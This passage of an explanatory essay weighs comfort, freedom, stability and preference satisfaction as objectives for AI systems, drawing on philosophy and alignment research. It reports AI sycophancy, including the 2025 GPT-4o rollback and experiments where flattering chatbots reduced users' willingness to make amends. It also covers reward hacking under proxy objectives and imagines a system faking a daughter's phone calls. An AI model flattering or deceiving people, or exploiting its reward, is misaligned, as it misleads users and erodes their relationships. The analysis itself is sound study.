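# Freedom, stability or comfort: which parts of human welfare an AI system should promote

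## What welfare is, and what it takes to make it an AI system's objective

A person's welfare, or well-being, is whatever is good for her in itself. People who accept that definition still disagree about what fits it. Some say welfare is feeling well, some say it is getting what one wants, and others list several goods, such as friendship, knowledge or freedom. Philosophers have long debated this question, and AI developers now face it too. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should make human flourishing a technical target, alongside the usual work on preventing harm. The group includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. A system with that target has to act on some view of what flourishing is, even if nobody has written it down.

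A component of welfare is one kind of thing that makes a life go better for the person living it. Four possible components matter most here. Comfort is pleasant experience and the absence of pain, strain and worry. Preference satisfaction is a person's getting what she wants, whether or not it feels good. Freedom covers both the range of worthwhile things she can do or be and whether she is the one who chooses among them. Stability is how reliably the goods in her life continue, including how likely she is to enjoy them in future and whether she keeps what she already has.

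### Good for her, and good in itself

The words "good for" in the definition make welfare narrower than goodness in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives two examples. The serenity of a Vermeer painting is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting. A gift to a development charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive the money, but whether it is good for the giver is an open question. So an AI system that talked a retired woman into giving away her savings might improve the world without improving her life. Whether it should do that is an ethical question, which is broader than the question of her welfare.

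The words "in itself" rule out things that are merely useful. Philosophers call something intrinsically good if it is good for a person in its own right, and instrumentally good if it is good because of what it leads to. Wealth is the standard example of an instrumental good, and the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) uses it. One way to tell the two apart is to keep asking what a thing is for. The woman wants a car so she can get to choir practice, and she wants to go to choir practice perhaps because she enjoys singing. Enjoyment doesn't seem to be for anything further. Now suppose a neighbour could drive her to the same practice, and she would enjoy it exactly as much. Someone who thinks she would still lose something by giving up the car probably thinks that being able to take herself there is worth something on its own. Much of the argument about freedom is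 about cases like this one.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon doubted that we need a notion of welfare at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought a theory of well-being would have to explain what unites such different things as personal relations and success in one's aims, and how they compare, and that no such theory is likely because so much depends on context. The reply is that people compare them all the time, as anyone must when offered a well-paid job hundreds of miles from her friends. That seems right, but people's ability to weigh these things case by case doesn't show that anyone could write down in advance how a machine should weigh them. On that point, Scanlon's doubt still seems partly justified.

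### Three families of theory

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, introduced the usual division of theories of welfare into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories.

Hedonists hold that welfare is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the best-known hedonist, measured an experience mainly by its duration and intensity. The view is appealing because agony is bad because of how it feels, and it seems odd that something could make my life worse if I never felt its effects. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give you any experience you liked while you lay plugged into it.

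On a desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Feeling satisfied because she wrongly believes she has it doesn't count. Economists favoured this approach because pleasure is hard to measure, whereas they could easily observe a person's choices and rank her preferences from them. But not every desire can count. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with a disease believed to be fatal, wanting him to be cured, and never hearing of him again. If the stranger recovers, it is hard to believe that Parfit's own life has gone better. Many desire theorists therefore count only a person's desires about her own life.

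Objective list theorists think some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, developing one's abilities, and being a good parent. His examples of bad things include being deceived and "being deprived of liberty or dignity". Critics find such lists élitist, since they imply that something can be good for a person who neither wants it nor enjoys it. The lists do imply this, but a view about what is good for someone does not by itself justify forcing it on them, and a list can include running one's own life among the goods.

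### Freedom, stability and comfort are goods, not theories

Freedom, stability and comfort are possible entries on a list of what is good for people, not three more theories alongside these. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, distinguishes enumerative theories of welfare, which list the things that are good for people, from explanatory theories, which give the reason they are good. He illustrates the difference with the Ten Commandments, which list wrong acts, and the theory that acts are wrong because God forbids them. The claim that freedom is good for people is enumerative. It doesn't explain why freedom is good, so people with very different theories can accept it.

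A hedonist can accept that freedom is good for people. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains that, for hedonists, goods such as friendship, a university degree or a lottery win benefit people because they increase pleasure or decrease pain. Freedom can do the same, since most people like arranging their own day, and a person with options can leave a situation that makes her miserable. A desire theorist will call freedom good for whoever wants it. A list theorist may count it as good in itself but doesn't have to. Fletcher's list, for example, contains achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue, but not freedom or stability.

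Lists of human interests often include security as a separate item, even though stability looks at first like only a means to welfare, because making something last is valuable only if the thing is good. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), which considers designing AI to promote whatever is good for a person, lists physical health and security alongside education, autonomy and social relationships. Comfort, defined as feeling well, is more or less the whole of welfare for a hedonist, whereas for Fletcher it would be one or two items out of six.

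If everyone agrees to promote a good, it often doesn't matter whether that good is a means or an end. The Happier Lives Institute points out that someone who is happy, successful, wise and loved has high well-being on every plausible theory. The measures used by different theories also tend to agree about what is good or bad for people, although a high income raises life satisfaction more than day-to-day mood. But the distinction matters when the end can be achieved without the means. If an AI system found that the retired woman felt just as well when it made all her decisions, a purely hedonist objective would give it no reason to leave any to her. Such cases seldom arise in ordinary policy, but a system that can search through thousands of possible arrangements for her life is much more likely to find one.

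### When the goods conflict

Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) contains the best-known argument over freedom, stability and comfort. The novel describes a state that keeps everyone safe, healthy and content. Its people "get what they want, and they never want what they can't get", because the state has conditioned them to want only what it can supply. The Controller, Mustapha Mond, defends this system in the name of happiness and stability, but he admits that it gives up better art, agreeing that *Othello* is superior to the entertainments he allows. His opponent, known as the Savage, says he doesn't want comfort and asks for freedom, real danger and poetry instead. The Controller replies that the Savage is claiming the right to be unhappy, along with disease, hunger and constant fear of tomorrow, and the Savage claims them all. Huxley invented this conflict, so the book isn't evidence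 of how often these goods conflict in practice, but it does show that a person could understand both sides and still have to choose between them.

The same conflict arises within a single household. In a hypothetical case, an AI system arranges the life of a retired woman who lives alone, and it can pursue one of three plans.

| Plan | Freedom: activities open to her each week | Stability: chance that her arrangements last the year | Comfort: score out of 10 |
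|---|---|---|---|
| A: her own home, and she still drives | 16 | 0.80 | 5 |
| B: a serviced flat with a fixed routine | 4 | 0.95 | 7 |
| C: her own home, and the system does nearly everything | 8 | 0.90 | 9 |

Plan A is best for freedom, plan B for stability and plan C for comfort. No plan is worse than another on all three, so the system cannot rule any of them out as a clear mistake. It also cannot add up the columns, because activities, probabilities and comfort points are different units. It needs a weight for each component, a number that sets how much one counts against another, and the table doesn't include any.

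### Objectives and written instructions

An objective is the quantity that designers train or program an AI system to increase. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, set the idea out formally. A reward function r gives every possible outcome o a number, r(o). A policy π is a way of behaving, and ρ(o | π) is the probability that the policy leads to that outcome. The system picks the policy that makes this sum, taken over all outcomes, as large as possible:

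Σ ρ(o | π) · r(o)

Suppose the designers of the woman's system make comfort its objective. For simplicity, suppose also that her comfort matches the figure in the table while her arrangements last and falls to zero if they break down. Plan A then scores 0.80 × 5 = 4.0, plan B scores 0.95 × 7 = 6.65, and plan C scores 0.90 × 9 = 8.1, so the system chooses C. Stability counts only as a means to comfort. The system would switch to B if the chance of plan C lasting fell below about 0.74. Freedom doesn't count in itself. Plan C could leave her one activity a week instead of eight and still score 8.1, unless the loss made her feel worse.

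A written instruction such as "Respect her independence" works differently because it has no number attached. The system has to interpret it and may have to set it aside when another instruction takes priority. OpenAI relies on this difference in the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". The models should instead follow a ranked set of instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI's reason is that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding what is moral for everyone.

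In practice the two overlap, because companies also train models on their documents. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude, a long statement of the values it wants Claude to have. Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses, and Anthropic can train later models on this data. When training favours responses that fit the text better, the text helps shape an objective.

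The rankings may capture the document badly. Even if they capture it well, Laukkonen and colleagues note, a model may learn a different internal objective that happened to match the right one during training. OpenAI describes the same problem, in which a model gives the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behaves differently in a new situation. So a sentence about freedom in a company's document is good evidence of what the company wants, but weaker evidence of what the model will do.

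### Why designers need proxies

Nobody can directly measure how well a person's life is going, so designers use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they care about. Marklund and colleagues write r* for the true reward, which expresses what the designers want, and r̂ for the proxy that the system actually maximises. Designers might write r̂ by hand, fit it to people's choices between pairs of outcomes, or derive it from a constitution. Each method sends the system a message about r*. A message of k bits can carry at most k bits of information about r*, and human preferences are too complicated to fit into a short message.

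An approximate objective may be adequate as long as it ranks the options in the right order. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines reward misspecification as a proxy's failure to preserve the true objective's ordering. It connects the result with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, a high proxy score goes with real quality. Later, the model reaches unfamiliar cases, where superficial features drive the score.

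*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even when a proxy M and a target V are positively correlated in the data, the policy with the highest expected M may not be the one with the highest expected V. For example, retired people who report more comfort may well have better lives on the whole, since health and company improve both. But a system rewarded for reported comfort could raise it without improving their health or company, by flattering them or asking how they feel just after lunch.

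Researchers disagree about how harmful this becomes. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under conditions they specify, virtually any fixed objective that scores outcomes leads a sufficiently capable system to catastrophe, unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, a system acting at random is safe, and a system with capabilities limited to the right degree is useful. The proof doesn't establish whether a household assistant meets the conditions, and the same paper acknowledges that most recorded cases of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in its objective, have been benign. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also notes that not every proxy becomes harmful, and that optimizing one harder does not always make things worse. The result depends on the measure, the choices open to the system and its surroundings,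 so designers have to test a proxy at the level of optimization they intend to use.

Every number in the table of plans is a proxy in this sense. In the count of 16 activities, a visit to her daughter has the same value as a trip to the post office. The 0.80 is the chance that her arrangements will last, and a high chance is good for her only if she would want them to last. Comfort seems easiest of the three to measure, because the system can ask her how she feels.

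## Comfort as the goal: the hedonist case and systems trained on how people feel

Comfort is a convenient objective for an AI system, and hedonists think it is also the correct one. If they are right, the system that chose plan C for the retired woman could ignore the freedom she lost under that plan, except where she missed it.

### The hedonist case

Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, defended comfort in nearly this sense. In the *Letter to Menoeceus* he explained that by pleasure he meant freedom from pain in the body and from disturbance in the mind, not feasting and drinking. He also thought that once all her pain has gone, a person can vary her pleasure but can't increase it. That means a good life requires little, since bread ends hunger as well as a banquet does, and someone content with bread has less to worry about.

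Bentham set no such limit on pleasure. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he judged a pleasure by its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness, and by whether it would lead to further pleasures or bring pains after it. A bottle of wine might give intense pleasure but bring pain later. Putting everything on one scale is a big practical advantage. Bentham would keep only the comfort column in the table of plans for the retired woman, and would adjust it for the chance that her arrangements last.

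Modern hedonists often defend the claim that nothing else counts by starting from the experience requirement, which holds that nothing can benefit or harm a person unless it affects what her experience is like. Ben Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, treats this as the right motivation for the view. Suppose a former colleague of the woman's makes fun of her every week to people she will never meet. She never hears about it, and nobody treats her any differently. The colleague is behaving badly, but it is hard to point to a moment at which her life gets worse. A hedonist will suspect that anyone who still thinks her life gets worse is imagining how she would feel if she found out.

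Hedonism adds a second premise to the experience requirement, that experiences are good or bad for us only because of how pleasant or unpleasant they are. Someone could accept the requirement but reject this premise, and think that an hour spent understanding a difficult poem is better for her than an equally pleasant hour in the bath. The premise is most convincing for pain. We can see why a kidney stone is bad for a patient without knowing anything about her goals or achievements.

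Many people also think that pain matters more than pleasure. Karl Popper (1945), in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, argued that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, whereas there is no similar call to increase the happiness of someone who is doing well anyway. A measure of comfort can reflect this view by multiplying the scores for unpleasant feelings by a number greater than one. If the number is 3, the woman's sore throat counts as minus 1.5 points instead of minus 0.5, and an evening's singing worth 2 points still outweighs it.

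If relieving suffering took absolute priority, no amount of singing could make up for the sore throat. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that a ruler who cared only about minimising suffering ought to kill everyone painlessly. An AI system with the same aim for one person might keep her permanently asleep. So suffering should probably get extra weight rather than absolute priority. But then designers have to choose that weight even if comfort is the system's only goal, and they can't work it out from how people feel.

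### How comfort can crowd out pleasure

The economist Tibor Scitovsky found a different complication, which is that comfort and pleasure are separate things. His book *The Joyless Economy* (1976) asked why Americans had grown much richer without becoming more satisfied. In one of its chapters, *The Pursuit of Novelty* (1992), he explained the distinction in terms of arousal, which is roughly how stimulated a person's nervous system is. Comfort depends on whether arousal is at its best level, while pleasure comes from changes in that level. He compared comfort to speed and pleasure to acceleration. Comfort in his sense is therefore narrower than feeling well, which includes both comfort and pleasure.

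In a simplified version of Scitovsky's account, a person is most comfortable when her arousal is at its best level, and she feels pleasure while it is moving toward that level. She can therefore feel pleasure only if her arousal has first moved away from that level. If the woman's system warms every room before she enters it and brings her a snack before she is hungry, her arousal stays close to its best level, and she never has the pleasure of coming in from the cold to a hot dinner. Epicurus thought that removing all pain gave a person the greatest possible pleasure, but on Scitovsky's account it could leave her with none.

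*The Cultural and Aesthetic Roots of The Joyless Economy* (Di Giovinazzo, 2022) traces some of this to Scitovsky's childhood summers on his family's estate in Hungary. The adults had every comfort and nothing to do, and he later described them as "too bored to enjoy their laziness" and too lazy to do anything about it.

People can end up in this position through their own choices. Stimulating activities, such as playing the violin, usually take skill, so the effort comes before the enjoyment. Comfort is available immediately, and mass production keeps making it cheaper. In *Scitovsky and the income-happiness paradox*, Pugno (2013) turned the argument into an economic model in which people's dissatisfaction may come from demanding too much comfort.

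Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher, drew wider conclusions in *Rationality, Joy and Freedom* (1996). He read Scitovsky as showing that comfort tempts people away from stimulation even though stimulation is more satisfying in the end. Sen thought this undermined economists' habit of treating utility as a single quantity. He also thought it made freedom more important, including the freedom to change one's own preferences, because someone settled in comfort may have to question what she wants before she can get anything better. A hedonist can accept most of this, since comfort and pleasure are both ways of feeling well and Scitovsky's argument gives her a reason to promote both. But the argument does make it less simple to measure welfare on a single scale.

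In *Scitovsky Was Right… and There is More*, Becchetti and Lubicz (2023) tested the idea using data from the European Social Survey, which covers about 30 countries. They treated smoking, obesity and hours of television as signs that a person consumes a lot of comfort goods, and years of education, volunteering, religious attendance and sport as signs of consuming stimulus goods. They compared people's life satisfaction after adjusting for income, age, work, marriage and country.

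In the wave with data on smoking and sport (about 30,000 usable responses), all three comfort goods were associated with lower satisfaction, while sport and religious attendance were associated with higher satisfaction. People who exercised every day scored 0.22 higher on the model's scale than people who never did, while being unemployed and looking for work was associated with a score 0.28 lower. Education had very little association with satisfaction once the model included income. In another wave, people with more education, volunteering and religious attendance were more likely to report learning new things and being absorbed in what they did, as Scitovsky would have predicted.

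This fits his account but is weak evidence for it. Unhappy people may watch more television, and ill people can't exercise. Smoking and obesity also damage health, so they are poor proxies for comforts such as a warm house and a good armchair. Becchetti and Lubicz tried to address reverse causation by using differences in education between the respondents' fathers. This works only if a father's education affects his child's interest in life solely through the child's own stimulating activities. In one of their checks, on over-50s with little schooling who neither volunteered nor attended services, the father's education still predicted how much people learned, which suggests that it has other effects.

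### Getting used to things

Pleasures tend to fade, a process psychologists call hedonic adaptation. Suppose a person's feelings depend only on how much better or worse her life is than what she is used to, and each month she gets used to half of the remaining difference. An improvement of 4 points then feels like 4 in the first month, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. However long the improvement lasts, the total never exceeds 8. If she later loses it, she feels worse by the same total while she adjusts to the loss.

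If people adapted completely to their circumstances, no fixed set of comforts would make them happier for more than a few months. A system that wanted to keep someone feeling good would have to keep improving her circumstances, introduce some variety, or stop her expectations from rising. But adaptation seems to be partial. In *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims*, Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978) asked people to rate their happiness from 0 to 5. Twenty-two lottery winners averaged 4.00 and 22 of their neighbours averaged 3.82, a difference small enough to be chance, but 29 people paralysed in accidents averaged 2.96. The study was very small and didn't follow anyone over time. Still, the accident victims' lower ratings are a good reason not to assume that people get used to everything, and they give some support to treating suffering as more urgent than extra luxury.

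### The experience machine

None of this addresses the hedonist's basic claim that only feelings count. Robert Nozick challenged that claim in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with a thought experiment about an "experience machine". You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. You could choose your experiences in advance, a couple of years at a time. Other people could plug in too, so you wouldn't need to stay outside to look after them. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life.

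As an argument against hedonism, it runs as follows.

1. If a person cared only about how her life felt, she would have no reason to refuse a machine that made it feel better.
2. Most people would refuse, even after setting aside worries about the machine breaking down.
3. They refuse because other things matter to them. Nozick suggested that people want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with reality.
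4. What matters to people in this way is part of what is good for them.
5. So feeling well isn't the only thing that is good for them.

Hedonists can dispute step 4, because people care about things that don't benefit them. A mother might refuse the machine out of loyalty to her children, which wouldn't show that staying outside was better for her. Most recent work is about step 3, though. People may refuse the machine because it would mean leaving the life they know.

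Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, tested whether a desire for contact with reality drives people's answers to Nozick by reversing his thought experiment. He asked students to imagine learning that someone had connected them to a machine by mistake, and that they could return to reality or stay and forget having been told. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46 percent chose to stay. The figure was 50 percent when the real life was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and 87 percent when it was life in a maximum-security prison. If contact with reality drove people's answers, far more of them should have wanted to leave.

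Dan Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, tried to eliminate the influence of familiarity. In a scenario close to Nozick's, 84 percent of participants refused to connect to the machine. He then asked other participants about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine half more. Of this second group, 55 percent thought the machine was the better choice for the stranger.

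These results considerably weaken the original thought experiment, but they don't show that hedonism is true. If only feelings mattered, the stranger should obviously choose the machine, and almost half of Weijers's participants disagreed. De Brigard's prison case also gives hedonism little support, because someone who thinks reality is one good among several would also expect people to give it up to avoid prison.

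Hedonists explain the remaining resistance as a habit learned in ordinary life, where people who chase real achievements and real friends usually end up happier than people who chase pleasant feelings. We come to value reality for its own sake, and go on valuing it in imaginary cases where it wouldn't make us happier. That could well be true, but a similar account could explain why we value almost anything, including pleasure, which presumably evolved because it got our ancestors to eat and have children. The explanation supports hedonism only if there is some independent reason to trust our attitude to pleasure more than our attitude to reality.

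A much smaller machine than Nozick's is easier to imagine. Suppose the retired woman's daughter has stopped calling, and the system starts calling her in the daughter's voice. The calls are warm and frequent, and she never learns that they are fake. If the experience requirement is true, nothing bad has happened to her. Many people will find this harder to accept than the case of the colleague abroad.

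### Writing comfort as an objective

The hedonist's goal is fairly easy to write down. Let ĥₜ be the system's prediction of how the person will feel at time t, positive for pleasant feelings and negative for unpleasant ones. The system maximises this sum:

E[ Σ γᵗ · ĥₜ ]

E is the same probability-weighted average over outcomes as in the general formula for an objective, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later feelings count for less. The formula includes all of Bentham's tests. The size of ĥ is intensity, the number of moments is duration, the average accounts for certainty, and γ accounts for nearness. Later pleasures and pains need no separate term because they are already in the sum.

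Whether a system flatters someone depends a lot on how far ahead it adds up feelings. Suppose that flattering the woman about a quarrel makes her feel 2 points better today but 0.3 points worse on each of the next 20 days, because the quarrel drags on. The total is 2 − 6 = −4, so a system that counts all three weeks won't flatter her, but one that stops counting when the conversation ends will.

Developers usually rely on proxies for feeling that are easy to record, such as users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, raters' judgments of which of two replies they approve of more, and whether people keep using the product. None of these measures feeling itself. People approve of unwelcome medical advice that they know is right, and they keep using apps that make them miserable.

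The comparison method shows how a small bias can become a large one. Developers typically train a second model, called a reward model, to give each reply a score r such that the probability of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose that, between two otherwise equal replies, raters pick the one that agrees with the user 55 percent of the time. The reward model will learn to give agreement a small bonus of about 0.2. A chatbot trained only to maximise r will then agree every time the replies are otherwise equal, rather than 55 percent of the time. Developers usually add terms that soften this effect. Even so, *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) attributes chatbots' tendency to be overly agreeable, which researchers call sycophancy, partly to training on human feedback.

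### What happens when systems learn from approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

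OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. A few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company relied on the favourable results and released it. Because OpenAI had changed several things at once, it isn't clear how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the problem. But the episode shows the weakness of checking a system with the same kind of evidence used to train it, since a test of whether people like the model won't catch flattery if they like being flattered.

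In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. When given posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who got the flattering version were about 25 percent more convinced that they were right and about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies about 9 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more likely to say they would return. The effects were larger in two experiments that gave another 1,605 people imaginary conflicts, where willingness to make amends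 fell by 28 and 21 percent. Some participants described the flattering chatbot as "objective".

Something similar seems to happen in politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 3,285 people, and PsyPost reports that people enjoyed the agreeable chatbots for the validation.

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference may come from people being told off. They also didn't measure how people felt in the following weeks, which a hedonist would want to know. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) addressed both gaps in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one, or none. The people with chatbots had 12 conversations about personal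 problems over three weeks.

After each conversation, the flattering chatbot's users felt better than the others. But over the three weeks, their emotional well-being was no better than that of people using the neutral or challenging chatbots. They were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than the neutral group was (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale, an effect size of 0.20), though they spent as much time with other people as before. The researchers think that friends and family seemed less satisfying by comparison, because the chatbot made people feel understood with so little effort. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the flattering one. They mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, not that its advice was more useful.

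The chatbots in this trial ran on a 2024 version of GPT-4o, with prompts telling it how to behave, so the results show how flattery affects people, not how much today's models flatter. They are the most useful results available on that effect. Training a system on which chatbot people choose, or on how they feel as they close the window, would teach it to flatter, but training it on how they felt over the whole three weeks would not have rewarded flattery.

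Continued use has the same problem. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers ran randomised trials with 3,534 people, adjusting a model's internal activity to make it seek a closer or more distant relationship with the user. Over four weeks, people found the relationship-seeking versions less enjoyable, consistent with hedonic adaptation, but they grew more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. An engineer who looked only at usage figures would think the product was improving, even though people were enjoying it less.

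Other evidence supports this. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed people who kept using social chatbots. Those who used them most at the first survey also tended to use them most at the second (a coefficient of 0.51), but heavy use had almost no direct association with later well-being (−0.02). The harm the study reports is indirect, through less contact with other people. The study was observational, so heavy users may have differed in other ways to begin with.

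Even a user's feeling of closeness to a system is weak evidence of whether it serves them well. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice every day for five days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations or had survey information about the user, and others had neither. How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it depended more on how often they had talked to it than on whether it had any information about them.

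### What better measurement would leave unsolved

We can sort these failures by imagining that the designers had a perfect meter of feeling and could add up its readings over a whole life. Most of the trouble with flattery would go away, since the system could detect that the good mood wore off. It would also stop counting attachment as a success when the enjoyment had gone. These are faults of the proxies, and so is the overheated house with its constant snacks. The meter would register the woman's boredom, and the system would start letting her get cold and hungry now and then, or might even arrange for her to miss a bus.

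Even a system that measured the woman's feelings perfectly would be a little disturbing, because it would treat everything else in her life as a means of improving them. If a drug or an electrode made her feel better than her friends did, the system would choose it over them. The flattery experiments raise a milder form of the same issue. Suppose the woman quarrels with her sister, never apologises, and feels fine about it for the rest of her life. The sister may be worse off, but a hedonist has to say that the woman has lost nothing.

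The forged phone calls would also continue. A hedonist can object that the woman might discover the truth, and that the pain would outweigh years of pleasant conversation. This gives a system that deceives badly a strong reason to be honest, but the objection weakens as the system gets better at deceiving her, because it depends entirely on the risk of discovery.

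## Giving people what they want: preference satisfaction as the goal

The forged phone calls look worse on a desire theory, on which a person is better off when she gets what she wants. The retired woman wants her daughter to call, and her daughter isn't calling. That desire goes unmet however warm the conversations are, even if the woman never learns the truth.

### The case for letting her decide

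The economist John Harsanyi defended this view as a principle of "preference autonomy". When deciding what is good for someone, he wrote, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) quotes him in a survey of the arguments. The argument that seems to persuade most people is that it is hard to see how we could benefit someone by giving her things that don't appeal to her at all. If the woman understands what a serviced flat would be like and still prefers her draughty house, a planner who insists that the flat is better for her is using a standard she doesn't share.

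The theory also saves designers from deciding what a good life contains. Nearly everyone wants friendship and knowledge, which would explain why these seem good for everyone. If someone truly had no interest in them, it is at least as plausible that they would not benefit him as that they would benefit him.

The biggest attraction of preferences for an AI system is that they supply the exchange rates missing from the table of plans. Suppose the woman likes plan A best (her own home, still driving), plan B least (the serviced flat), and puts plan C, where the system does nearly everything, in between. The system can give A the value 1 and B the value 0. It then offers her a choice between C for certain and a gamble that leads to A with probability p and to B otherwise, and adjusts p until she doesn't mind which she gets. If that happens when p is 0.7, C is worth 0.7.

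John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that this method works for anyone whose preferences meet four conditions. She must be able to rank any two options, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C. Her preferences must change smoothly as the probabilities change, and adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options must not reverse her preference between them. Such a person acts as if she were maximising the expected value of a single number, her utility. That number reflects freedom, stability and comfort in whatever proportions she cares about them, so nobody else has to choose the weights.

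### Actual, revealed and informed preferences

"What she wants" could mean at least three things. Heathwood describes someone who longs for a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Suppose the retired woman has the same craving and the same unknown allergy, but when she orders through a café's app, she taps the cheesecake at the top of the menu out of habit. Her revealed preference, the one an observer would infer from her choice, is for cheesecake. Her actual preference is for cherry pie. Her informed preference, what she would want if she knew and fully appreciated the facts, is for the apple tart, the closest thing to cherry pie that she can safely eat.

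Many philosophers have chosen informed preferences as the target. James Griffin pointed out a problem: with enough education he might come to love caviar, but giving him caviar now would do him no good. One fix is to ask what his informed self would want for his present self. But the informed self might find the present self's ignorance pathetic and not care what happens to him. If we stipulate that the informed self wants only what is good for the present self, the theory becomes circular.

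Heathwood thinks a desire theorist needs only actual desires. Eating the pie is good for the woman in itself, because she badly wants it, but it is bad for her overall because the allergic reaction frustrates so many of her other desires, such as not feeling sick and getting to choir practice. This version is also easier to build into an AI system. The system would have to predict what she will want next week, which is difficult, but it wouldn't have to work out what she would want if she were perfectly informed.

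### Assistance games

A system can't observe any of these preferences directly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed making the system's ignorance part of the problem it has to solve, in a set-up researchers now usually call an assistance game. An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's goals from her behavior. If a robot simply adopted those goals, it might watch someone make coffee every morning and end up trying to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot's goal is always that the person gets what she wants, but it doesn't know at the start what that is.

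1. The game starts with a state of the world and a value of θ, which describes what the person wants. She knows θ. The machine knows only how likely each possible value is.
2. She and the machine both act, and each sees what the other did.
3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, their actions and θ. The machine therefore does well only when she does.
4. The machine updates its beliefs about θ based on her action, the world moves to a new state, and they both act again.

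Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A person wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her, where θ is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to every θ, and predicts that she will make two staples if θ is below a third, one of each if it is in the middle third, and two paperclips otherwise. If she makes two staples, the robot infers that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with an average of 1/6. At that average, 90 staples are worth 90 × 5/6 = 75, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15, so the robot makes 90 staples.

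The person also has a reason to teach. Suppose that θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples, and that the robot now assumes she always makes whatever is worth most to her on her own turn. Two staples would be worth 1.02 to her, and one of each would be worth 1.00. If she makes two staples, the robot will make 90 more, worth 45.9, but if she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore does better by giving up 0.02 on her own turn to show the robot her preferences more clearly. A machine that assumes people are simply doing what they like best can misread them when they are trying to show it something.

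Early assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled the approach to an environment with about 10^400 possible goals. The approach is appealing in the retired woman's case because a system unsure whether she drives because she enjoys it or because she has no other way to get to choir would have a reason to ask before selling the car. But the formal definition assumes that she knows her own preferences, θ, and that they never change.

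### Learning from comparisons

Developers of chatbots mostly learn preferences in a simpler way, by asking people which of two replies is better. To get from choices to utilities they need a theory of how people choose, and the most common one assumes that people usually pick the better option but make random mistakes. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(βU), where U is its expected utility and β measures how reliable the person is. With two options, this becomes

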